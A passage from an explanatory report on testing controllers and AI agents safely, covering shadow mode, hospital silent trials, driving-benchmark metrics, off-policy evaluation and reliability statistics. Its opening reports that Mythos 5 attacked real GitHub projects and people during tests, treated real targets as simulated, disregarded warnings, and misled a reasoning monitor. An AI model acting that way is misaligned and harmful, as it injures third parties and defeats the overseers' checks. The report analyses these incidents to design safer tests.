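Anthropic calls this momentum, meaning that the model's own progress notes made its strategy look already approved. Mythos 5 was unusually prone to beginning the attack. Three other models Anthropic tested under similar conditions did so in 0% to 13% of replays, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

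AISI found warnings less effective. Its researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, edited to state that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). This may be because the summary described a plan already under way, which would fit Anthropic's results.

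Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, that the model often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. Their experiments were simulations, so a model that called its targets simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. That makes it hard to say how often the same model would attack real people. They still recommend treating such attacks as evidence of a fault, because the same bad reasoning could lead a model to conclude that real targets are simulated.

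### What "this is only a test" achieves

Telling an AI agent that it is in a test can change what it does, because the agent treats its instructions as evidence about its situation. An altitude-hold program, by contrast, computes the same motor power whatever anyone writes in its instructions.

Telling an agent that it is isolated from live systems does not make a test safer. If the isolation holds, the agent cannot reach the live system anyway, so the statement prevents no harm. If the isolation fails, the statement is false and gives the agent a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which made each real website look like part of the exercise. The company thinks a truthful statement might have changed their behaviour.

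Testers still have a reason to use such statements, because a model that refuses to attack may get a low score that does not reflect its ability. The best replacement is probably to list the systems the agent may attack and tell it to stop and report if it finds itself anywhere else. Those instructions remain correct even if someone has left a connection open. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in replays that included clues that the attack was unauthorised. But AISI's agents strayed even though they had instructions about which networks were in bounds, so such instructions reduce the risk without removing it.

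British and Commonwealth forces use the phrase "no duff" to report a real casualty during an exercise. It works because nobody includes it in an exercise script. Hawaii's recording, by contrast, put the words for a real emergency into a drill. AI testers could likewise reserve a message that means "this is real, stop" and never use it in a simulation. An agent might still dismiss it as part of the scenario, particularly once an attack is under way, so the testers would also need a way to cut off its access.

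The system that cuts off access shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of what is happening. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, on its three main incidents. The monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Separate monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but they still need testing on incidents that Anthropic hadn't already studied. After its own investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

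## Shadow mode: running a new controller beside the live one

Shadow mode needs isolation in only one direction. The decisions of the new controller, here called the *candidate*, must not reach the plant. Test drives with a human supervisor are sometimes called "shadow driving", but in those the candidate steers the vehicle.

### Two programs on one flight

Suppose the delivery company has rewritten its altitude-hold program and wants to run the new version beside the old one on a working drone. The procedure has six steps:

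1. Copy the inputs, so that both programs receive the same barometer reading at the same moment.
2. Block the candidate's outputs. The safest way is to leave out the code that writes to the motors, so that no wrong setting can connect them.
3. Store each decision as the candidate makes it, along with the input, the time, the program version and the live program's decision.
4. Compare the two decisions.
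5. Sort the disagreements by cause.
6. Find out which program was right, using evidence that neither program had.

At ten updates a second, a ten-minute flight produces 6,000 pairs of decisions. If 300 of them differ by more than the tolerance, it makes more sense to count episodes of disagreement than individual pairs, because one cause can affect many consecutive pairs. Four seconds of sunlight on the barometer, for example, could account for 40 of the 300.

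Storing decisions as they happen matters because data changes afterwards. A hospital laboratory might enter a blood result at 14:00 but file it under 11:00, when the nurse took the sample. A program that replays the day's records that evening would use the result three hours before it was available, and its predictions would look better than they could have been in live use.

To find out which program was right, the drone team could fit a laser rangefinder and compare both programs with the height it measures over flat ground. Other decisions need human judgement. *Shadow mode deployments*, a software practitioner's account, describes programs that classified customers' messages so that a company could send automatic answers. In shadow mode, the programs logged their decisions but sent nothing, while staff checked a sample by hand. Within days the team knew the programs' *precision*, the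 share of flagged messages that deserved a flag, and their *recall*, the share of messages deserving a flag that received one. Measuring recall requires checking some of the messages the programs did not flag, as well as those they did.

### Copying live traffic in software

Software companies use shadow mode before releasing new versions of a service. *Deploying Machine Learning Models in Shadow Mode (2019)*, a guide for engineers, describes an imaginary bank with a new credit model. A mistake in preparing the model's data makes some customers' student-loan payments look like ordinary spending, so the model gives them slightly worse scores. Nothing crashes, and the bank issues thousands of loans at the wrong rate before anyone notices. In shadow mode, the bank could have compared the model's live inputs with those from development before using it to issue loans.

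The program can pass each request to both versions and return only the old version's answer, or the network equipment can copy each request to a separate server. Either method can repeat a request's effects, so a customer who places one order might pay twice and receive two emails. Engineers therefore replace operations such as payments and emails with dummy responses in the shadow copy, and label its requests.

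The guide recommends running the candidate separately so that a slow response doesn't hold up the live one. Customers then won't notice the candidate's delays, so the log has to record them. If the service must answer within 100 milliseconds and the candidate takes 150, the candidate would fail in live use even if every answer in the log were correct.

Running two systems may take twice the computing capacity at peak times. Copying only one request in ten would cut most of the extra cost, but it wouldn't show whether the candidate can handle full traffic. Engineers must also keep the candidate's errors from waking the staff on call, without silencing alarms about the live service. They also need a quick way to turn the shadow off. If the switch is inside a phone app, the company may have to publish a new version of the app to use it.

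The length of the run depends on traffic. A busy website may collect enough data in a few hours, while a quiet service may need months. A run that covers only weekdays won't show what happens at weekends.

### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals also run AI models in shadow mode, where the model makes predictions about current patients but the doctors treating them don't see the predictions. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) list several names for this practice in *Artificial intelligence in context*, including "silent trial" and "shadow evaluation".

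*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its predictions could spare other infants painful tests. The table gives the model's results. *AUROC* is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than random guessing. *Sensitivity* is the share of obstructed kidneys it flags, and *specificity* is the share of unobstructed kidneys it does not flag.

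| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out part of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, adjusted for age and side of the body | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, also with images converted to the original file format | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

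In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney. The new patients were younger, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but adjusting for both hardly helped. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and the network had apparently come to depend on some trace of the JPEG format. More tests on the old images would not have revealed this dependence.

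The 0.85 result comes from the same patients the team used to diagnose the fault, so the second silent trial, with new patients, is better evidence. In that trial, the improved model still raised many false alarms. The trial included 75 obstructed kidneys and 636 others. At the reported rates, the model would have flagged about 73 of the obstructed ones and 293 of the others, so only about one flag in five would have been right. A doctor who ordered more tests for every flag would test many infants unnecessarily, although usual care already involves repeated scans.

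Other hospitals have used silent trials for different decisions. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, where a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over the first six months of 2024. The hospital could compare each prediction with how long the child actually stayed, so nobody had to judge whether the model was right. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that a British team ran a chest X-ray system in shadow and used the results to choose its settings and prepare a safety case.

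There is no agreed standard for running such a trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a review that found huge variations in method. Some trials reported measures that were of no use to doctors, and others gave no details of how the model had performed in the clinic. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also describes silent trials as useful but not yet standardised. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists sensible checks for a model that recommends heart drugs, including missing data, delays, accuracy in different groups of patients, and how often a patient is unlike any in the training data.

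If the chest X-ray system spots a tumour that the radiologist missed, the patient gains nothing while the result stays in a log. A researcher who warns the doctor helps the patient but changes the outcome that the trial was going to measure. It seems best to decide before the trial which findings researchers should report to the doctor, and to analyse those cases separately.

### Rare inputs and false alarms

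Shadow mode is especially good at finding rare inputs, because it can run wherever the live system already works. Tesla described its method in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, extracts of which appeared in Automotive Testing Technology International. The company said that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars ran automated-driving features in the background without operating the controls, which let it compare the features with its existing driver-assistance system and with what drivers did.

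A situation that arises once in a million miles would come up about 1,000 times in a billion miles, while fifty test cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would meet it two or three times a year. Tesla said it analysed data from billions of miles, but the published extracts don't include how many of those miles had a new feature running in shadow, or how often the features disagreed with drivers. Tesla also used the letter to explain why it had tested no cars in autonomous mode on California's public roads that year. The letter is good evidence that Tesla used shadow mode on a large scale, but not of how well the features drove.

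Ordinary tests also tend to miss false alarms. A new tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft will pass too close to each other might catch all 40 staged conflicts in a laboratory test. In shadow mode it might assess 5,000 pairs a day, and if it wrongly warned about 1% of them, controllers would get 50 false warnings a day once it went live and would soon learn to ignore it.

It can be hard to tell which warnings in a shadow run are false. If a tool warns that two aircraft will come too close and they then pass safely, an air traffic controller may have turned one of them away in time. The engineers would have to estimate from the earlier flight paths how close the aircraft would have come without that instruction. An emergency-braking feature in a car poses the same problem whenever the driver brakes too. A shadow run also can't show how air traffic controllers would respond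 to the warnings, since they never see them.

### When the live system is wrong

The share of decisions on which the candidate matches the live system is easy to calculate, so teams may be tempted to treat it as a score. Suppose the decision is yes or no, the live system is right 90% of the time, the candidate is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 decisions:

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong |
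|---|---|---|
| **Live system right** | 855 | 45 |
| **Live system wrong** | 95 | 5 |

The live system and the candidate agree on 860 of 1,000 decisions, or 86%. An exact copy of the live system would agree on 100% but be right on only 90%. If the company had required 95% agreement, it would have rejected the better program and accepted the copy.

Reviewers find that the candidate was right in 95 of the 140 disagreements and the live system in the other 45, so the candidate made 50 fewer mistakes. The reviewers should not know which system made which decision, because people may favour the one they are used to. Reviewing the disagreements is enough to compare the two systems, but it won't reveal the five cases in which both were wrong, so the team has to check some agreements as well. On the drone, for example, sunlight may mislead both programs equally because they read the same barometer.

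The answer taken as correct can also come from the live system. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery to clear it. This definition is reasonable, but it assumes the surgeons' decisions were correct. If they operated on some infants who would have recovered without surgery, a model that predicted the recovery would be scored as wrong.

### Two centimetres a step

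Suppose a steering program updates ten times a second, and each update would put the car 2 centimetres too far to the right. In shadow mode, a human driver keeps the car near the middle of the lane, so every update starts from a roughly centred car. After five seconds the log contains 50 errors of 2 centimetres, which makes the steering look excellent.

If the program steers and nothing corrects the error, the car is 1 metre off course after 50 steps. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after 40 steps, or four seconds.

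If each error were equally likely to go left or right, most would cancel, and the car would typically be only about 14 centimetres out after 50 steps (2 × √50). The average size of the error is 2 centimetres in both cases. An average that counts left as negative and right as positive would be 2 centimetres for the drifting program and close to zero for the other, so engineers can find this fault in a shadow log if they keep the signs.

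The shadow log contains little evidence of how the program would behave once the car had drifted, because the driver seldom lets the car get far off centre. A good steering program would steer back. If it removed a tenth of the offset at each step, the drift would level off at 20 centimetres, where the correction matches the new error. A program that had learned only from well-centred driving might instead make larger errors the further the car strayed.

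Shadow mode can also make a good controller look bad. Many controllers add up their past errors to remove a small, persistent one. Suppose the old altitude-hold program keeps the drone 3 centimetres too low, and the candidate commands an extra 0.5 metres per second of climb for every metre-second of accumulated error. In live operation, the candidate would raise the drone and the total would stop growing. In shadow mode the drone stays low, and after 100 seconds the candidate is commanding an extra 1.5 metres per second. This effect is called *windup*, and an engineer who doesn't know about it would probably report a dangerous fault. Resetting the total at regular intervals avoids the false alarm, but then the test no longer covers that part of the controller.

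### Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving

Researchers have measured how well open-loop results predict closed-loop driving. Most of these studies use recorded drives rather than live shadow runs, but in both cases the car goes where the human driver takes it. The closed-loop results come mostly from simulators, so they also only approximate driving on the road.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two models with identical prediction errors could drive very differently. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that programs with better open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores on nuPlan, a benchmark based on 1,300 hours of real driving. The table shows some of the results, out of 100. In the closed-loop test, other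 cars reacted to the program's driving.

| Program | How it plans | Open loop | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Simple rules for following a lane and the car ahead | 38 | 77 |
| PDM-Open | A small neural network that receives only the route and the car's own motion | 86 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | Simulates 15 possible paths and chooses the best | 42 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | As PDM-Closed, with a network adjusting the later part of the plan | 84 | 92 |
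| Recorded human drive | None | 100 | 80 |

PDM-Open receives no information about other vehicles, yet it had the best open-loop score of any program. It predicted which lane the human would choose, but when it drove, its errors accumulated until it could leave the road. IDM sometimes took a safe lane that the human had not chosen, which lowered its open-loop score.

PDM-Hybrid shows that an open-loop score may have little to do with driving. The simulator acts only on the first two seconds of each plan, and PDM-Hybrid's network changes only the rest. Those changes doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without affecting how the car drove.

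*Towards learning-based planning (2024)* points out that the other cars in nuPlan's reactive test follow rules similar to IDM's, which may give IDM an unfair advantage. But IDM also beat PDM-Open by 76 to 50 when the other cars followed their recorded paths, so the similarity can't explain the whole gap.

Another benchmark had a similar problem. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) showed that a program could reach the best open-loop planning results using little more than the car's own motion. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) notes that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful. A program that mostly carries on as before will therefore usually be close to what the human did.

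Aich and colleagues tested open-loop measures over longer and more varied simulated routes, and found that the measures predicted driving performance even less well than earlier studies had suggested. They then gave more weight to errors in situations where the model was unsure. They measured this uncertainty by running the model several times with random parts of its network switched off and recording how much its outputs varied. The weighting improved the correlation with driving performance by over 13%, and by more on a small remote-controlled car in the real world.

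Newer open-loop measures check whether a plan would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, instead of measuring its distance from the human's path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same programs on two benchmarks. Distance from the human's path predicted closed-loop scores poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven programs. Perfect prediction would give −1, since a smaller distance should mean better driving. The safety-based score predicted closed-loop scores much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight programs.

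With only seven programs, even a correlation of −0.7 would not be statistically significant, so the first result doesn't rule out a useful relationship. With only eight, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.5. The programs also differed in their cameras, networks and training data. Wang and colleagues cite work by the driverless taxi operator Waymo showing that, within one family of models, open-loop error predicts closed-loop failures in a regular way. A company comparing two versions of its own program may therefore learn more from open-loop tests than a researcher comparing rival designs.

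Even the safety-based score misranked some programs. SafeDrive was the best of the eight programs at avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and came third in the open-loop ranking. It fell to fifth in closed loop, where excessive caution loses points. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays build up. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing in an open-loop test, but on a whole route it may miss a green light and run out of time. *WorkIng (2026)*, a benchmark for driving through roadworks, found a similar trade-off between two programs, one of which drove more aggressively while the other broke fewer rules. Open-loop replay can't show this trade-off because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

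*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on ordinary turns at junctions. In an open-loop test, the models produced acceptable plans for 86–95% of the turns. In three closed-loop simulators, they completed only 9–68%, even though the passing rules were more lenient. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%.

They also measured how much worse a model's plans got once it was driving. Inside junctions in one simulator, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human's path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by itself.

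Small errors in direction caused the most failures. Gao and colleagues tested three of the models on turns they normally passed. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways at the start of the junction caused one failure in 176 runs, but rotating it by 4 degrees towards its weaker side made the models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns. A car that points 4 degrees off course moves about a metre sideways for every 15 metres it travels, so one error in direction has the same effect as a sideways error repeated at every step. Correcting the direction of each plan, typically by less than 2 degrees, rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while corrections of the same size in a random direction rescued three.

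Results also vary between closed-loop simulators. One model passed 68% of turns in one simulator and 9% in another, and models did best in the simulators their developers had used. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2026)*, a survey, therefore recommends testing on at least one set of real recordings and one simulator that reacts to the car. A bad open-loop result is still a good reason to stop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving (2026)* treats a good one as supporting evidence only, because open-loop tests can't measure whether a program recovers from its own errors.

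### Estimating live performance from logs

When the live system happens to do what the candidate would have done, engineers can sometimes tell from the log how the candidate would have performed. *Off-policy evaluation* uses these cases and adjusts for how often they occur.

Suppose the delivery company's scheduler sends each drone along the river or through the park, partly at random. On calm days it chooses the park 40% of the time, and on windy days 10%. The candidate would always choose the park. After 1,000 deliveries, the log contains these results for the park:

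| Weather | All deliveries | Sent through the park | On time through the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 500 | 200 | 180 |
| Windy | 500 | 50 | 20 |

Of the 250 park deliveries, 200 were on time, or 80%. That figure is too high because most of those deliveries were on calm days. To correct it, the company weights each delivery by 1 divided by the probability that the live system would choose its route. A calm park delivery then counts as 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5 deliveries, and a windy one as 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. With 180 calm and 20 windy deliveries on time, the estimate becomes (180 × 2.5 + 20 × 10) ÷ 1,000, which is 65%.

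When the controller makes a series of decisions, the general formula is:

*V* = (1/*n*) × Σ (*w* × *G*)

Here *V* is the candidate's estimated performance, *n* is the number of recorded sequences, and *G* is the result of each one, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. The weight *w* of a sequence is a product with one factor per step:

*w* = (*p*₁ ÷ *q*₁) × (*p*₂ ÷ *q*₂) × … × (*p*ₜ ÷ *q*ₜ)

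At each step, *p* is the probability that the candidate would choose the recorded action in that situation, and *q* is the probability that the live system would. If the candidate would never choose one of the recorded actions, the whole sequence has a weight of zero.

Long sequences are a problem because the two controllers rarely match at every step. If the candidate's choice in each situation is fixed, and the live system has a 90% chance of making the same choice at each step, the chance that they match at all 100 steps is 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. Each matching sequence then has to represent nearly 38,000 sequences.

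With 10,000 recorded sequences, there is a 77% chance that none matches, and the formula then scores the candidate zero however good it is. With a million, about 27 would match, and one more failure among them would lower the estimate by nearly 4 percentage points. This is why Aich and colleagues say the method has high variance in complex settings.

Shorter sequences are far easier, since the two systems would match 35% of the time over ten steps. Engineers can also cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces a bias. Another option is to train a model to predict the results of actions that the live system didn't take. The estimate then relies partly on that model, which can be wrong in the same ways as any other simulator.

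The method doesn't work if the live system never takes the candidate's action. The old altitude-hold program always gives the same command for the same readings, so wherever the candidate would give a different one, *q* is zero and the log contains no data to reweight. The company could add small random changes to the live commands, but it would then be experimenting on the drone in flight.

Doctors do vary their decisions, which is one reason *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials before a randomised trial of medical AI. But nobody records the probability that a surgeon would have operated, so researchers have to estimate it from the patient's notes. If surgeons operate on the sickest infants for reasons they don't write down, surgery will look more harmful than it is, and a model that recommends fewer operations will look better than it is.

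## How many trouble-free runs justify the next stage

After each stage, somebody has to decide whether the test record is good enough to move on. A record with no failures is the simplest to judge. Suppose the new altitude-hold program has made 300 test flights without straying more than 50 centimetres from its target. It may still fail one day, but the record limits how high its failure rate can plausibly be.

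### The rule of three

If each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* flights without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean flights is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 clean flights are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%, though luck could also explain them.

The general rule comes from setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

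When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. By this *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* independent runs without failure is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for *n* above 30 to surgeons who have yet to see a particular complication. For 10 runs, it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

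Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 flights without a failure. At ten minutes each, one drone flying without a break would need nearly seven months. A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so a program that fails once has to fly about 470 times to support the same 1% limit. Two failures raise the 3 to about 6.3.

### Driving 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock's RAND report *Driving to Safety* applied this reasoning to automated cars. The American road death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and they would have to do it without a death. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the cars would have to drive until about 96 people had died, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

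The 95% level is a convention. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles would be enough. The argument was not new. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, complained that the RAND work ignored two aerospace papers published almost 25 years earlier.

Waymo's fleet has now reached this scale. Waymo (2026) reported more than 220 million miles without a human driver up to the end of March, and 271.3 million by the end of June. At that pace it would have passed 275 million about a week later. The company still says it has too few miles to compare deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so a good record differs from an ordinary one by only two or three deaths. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

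It takes less testing to measure the rate of more frequent events. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, where human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. The 95% upper limit on a count of three is about 8, still far below 58. Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used public crash reports, so others can repeat it.

### When 300 runs are worth fewer

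The rule of three assumes that the runs are independent. If the company makes ten flights a day for 30 days, each day's flights share the same weather, battery and ground crew. If a day's flights always succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 30 independent results, and the limit would be about 10%. In a simulator with no random element, even 300 repeats of one flight provide no more evidence than one run.

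Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model correlated runs with two unknowns, the overall failure rate and the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. Suppose a program fails 1% of its flights, but a failure is followed by another 90% of the time, perhaps because a sensor stays wet. Failures then come in clumps of about ten, with long clean stretches between them. The chance of 300 clean flights in a row is 73%, compared with 5% if failures were independent.

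Trouble-free runs also provide no evidence about conditions that did not arise during them. If all 300 flights took place in light winds, and the program always fails in the strong winds that make up 5% of deliveries, its real failure rate is at least 5%. In a random sample of 300 ordinary deliveries, about 15 would have met strong winds. Rarer conditions need more flights. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3,000 flights for a 95% chance of meeting a condition that arises once in 1,000. Waymo notes that its cities have no appreciable snow, and it leaves motorways out of the comparison because its cars have driven few miles on them. The inertial software that caused the loss of the first Ariane 5 had worked without failure on Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed more slowly.

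Finally, software updates complicate the count. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests to use the same software version as the claim, which on a strict reading resets the count to zero after every update. Waymo instead pools the miles from all its releases, because splitting them would weaken the statistics, and relies on a separate process to approve each new version. The pooled miles show whether its cars have been safer than human drivers so far, but they are weaker evidence about the latest release.

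*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) proposes counting a car's earlier running at partial weight when the car moves to a new area. A crude version for the drone shows how much the limit depends on the weight. Suppose the old program made 2,000 clean flights and the updated one has made 200. The limit is 1.5% if the old flights count for nothing, 0.43% if they count at a quarter weight, and 0.14% if they count in full. The company should fix the weight before it sees the new results, since it could otherwise choose whichever one gave a pass.

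### Stretching real runs with simulated ones

Simulated flights cost little, and a few real ones can correct their results. Suppose the company makes 100 real flights, then simulates each one with the same wind, load and target height. The real flights strayed from their targets by 12 centimetres on average, and the simulated versions by 11. The company also simulates 100,000 flights across all the conditions it expects, and these average 10 centimetres. The 1-centimetre gap between the two simulated averages suggests that the 100 real flights were slightly harder than usual, so the company subtracts 1 centimetre from the real average and reports 11. A simulator that always reads 3 centimetres too low would not change this result, because the same error affects both simulated averages and cancels.

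Statisticians call the simulated result a *control variate*. The full method multiplies the 1-centimetre correction by a factor chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the correlation between real flights and their twins is *ρ*, and the simulated average is known precisely, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² of what it was. At a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.19, so 100 real flights are as precise as about 526 (100 ÷ 0.19) would be without the simulation. With *n* real runs and a limited number *k* of extra simulated ones, the variance falls to 1 − *ρ*² × *k*/(*k* + *n*) of what it was (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Sim2Val*).

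| Correlation | What 100 real runs are worth, simulated average known precisely | The same, with only 300 extra simulated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 110 | 107 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 123 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 158 |
| 0.9 | 526 | 255 |
| 0.99 | 5,025 | 377 |

Most of the benefit comes at very high correlations, which are hard to reach. Luo and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.995 when they measured how close a car came to other vehicles at junctions. With 138 real drives and 781 simulated ones, they matched the precision of 807 real drives. Their simulator rebuilt each scene from the recording of a real drive, which probably raised the correlation.

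For a four-legged walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulated runs barely improved the estimate. Luo and colleagues trained a small model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commands given to the robot, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the variance of the estimate fell by only about 6%, because the 50 real runs used to train the model could not also be used in the estimate.

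In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues tested robot arms that pick up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They paired 60 real trials with simulated copies and added hundreds more simulated trials. They saved just over 25% of the real trials when the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and just over 20% when it was 0.59. When they dropped the most difficult starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and they saved none.

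The formula above would predict a saving of nearly half at 0.72. Badithela and colleagues got less partly because they used confidence intervals that are guaranteed to hold for small samples. They warn that the usual control-variate intervals have no such guarantee. In their tests, those intervals sometimes missed the true value more often with more simulated runs, so a company with few real flights could become more confident and less accurate by simulating more. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) has since applied the technique to training. Its method resets a simulator to each state the real robot was in, repeats the same action, and uses the comparison to correct simulated data.

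All of this concerns averages. If none of the 100 real flights failed, there is no variation in failures for the simulator to predict, so the method can't make 100 failure-free flights count as 526. The company could apply it to something that varies on every flight, such as the largest height error, but would then have to argue separately that a small average error makes a dangerous one unlikely.

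### Counting what the engineers already knew

The rule of three ignores earlier evidence, such as months of passed bench tests. Bayesian methods can include this evidence in a *prior*, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before the test, and then update the prior with the results. According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), the answer depends heavily on the prior when there are few or no failures, and nobody can justify a complete prior.

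*Conservative Bayesian inference* needs only a partial statement of prior belief. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 and claims nothing more. The method then searches all the priors that fit this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

Suppose the drone company can justify that 80% and wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100. The least favourable prior puts 80% on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and 20% on a rate just above 1 in 100. After *n* clean flights, the confidence is

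0.8 × 0.999^*n* ÷ (0.8 × 0.999^*n* + 0.2 × 0.99^*n*)

This reaches 95% after 173 flights, compared with about 300 under the rule of three. Starting at 50% would raise the number to 326, starting at 90% would cut it to 83, and an assessor who starts at 95% would need no flights.

So most of the confidence in a system can come from the prior, and the engineers who supply that prior usually want the program to pass. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that high prior confidence could reduce the mileage needed for automated cars to a feasible level. That is true, but someone then has to defend the prior. Bench results are a fair basis for the prior only to the extent that the bench reproduces flight conditions.

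Poor records are another weakness. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can override a car's planned move. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, but many logs record only that it failed, not how. They found that even a cautious reading of such logs can give dangerously optimistic conclusions.

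Other statisticians think this approach is too cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a deliberately pessimistic figure can distort decisions based on it. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when people combine several such figures. If five parts of a drone each pass 300 tests, adding their 1% failure-rate limits gives 5%. All five rates are very unlikely to be at their limits at once, and if every possible rate was considered equally likely before testing, the 95% limit for the total is about 3%.

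Whether to use a best estimate or a worst case depends on the decision. A best estimate is more useful for choosing between two programs, but the worst case seems the right place to start when deciding whether to fly over a school.

### A promotion rule for the drone

Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues that ties staged deployment to these calculations. The system gets limited exposure at first, and each safe period justifies a prediction about the next one. A simple version of the calculation shows why the steps should be small. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next *m* flights are clean after *n* clean ones is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 300 clean flights, the next 30 have a 91% chance of being clean, but the next 300 have only a 50% chance.

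The table gives a possible rule for the altitude-hold program, with illustrative numbers. A failure means straying more than 50 centimetres from the target.

| Stage | Runs | To pass | What sends the program back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | 30,000 simulated flights, drawn at random from a list of expected conditions | No failures | Any failure: correct the code and start again |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | 473 flights in real time | At most one failure, and no missed deadlines | A second failure or a missed deadline: return to software-in-the-loop with the measured delays added |
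| Integrated rig | 30 runs of each listed breakdown, such as a dead barometer | The correct response every time | A wrong response: return to hardware-in-the-loop |
| Shadow mode | 300 deliveries over at least 30 days, including every listed condition | No dangerous command traced to the new program | An input missing from the simulator: add it and return to software-in-the-loop |
| Limited live trial | 300 flights | No failures | Any failure: return to the earliest stage that could have shown it |

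Allowing one failure in 473 flights supports the same 1% limit on the failure rate as allowing none in 299, but the longer test is less likely to fail a good program. A program that fails on average once in 1,000 flights has a 74% chance of passing the shorter test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one. That improvement is worth the extra flights on a bench, where a failure does no harm. In the live trial a failure could hurt someone, so the first one should stop the test.

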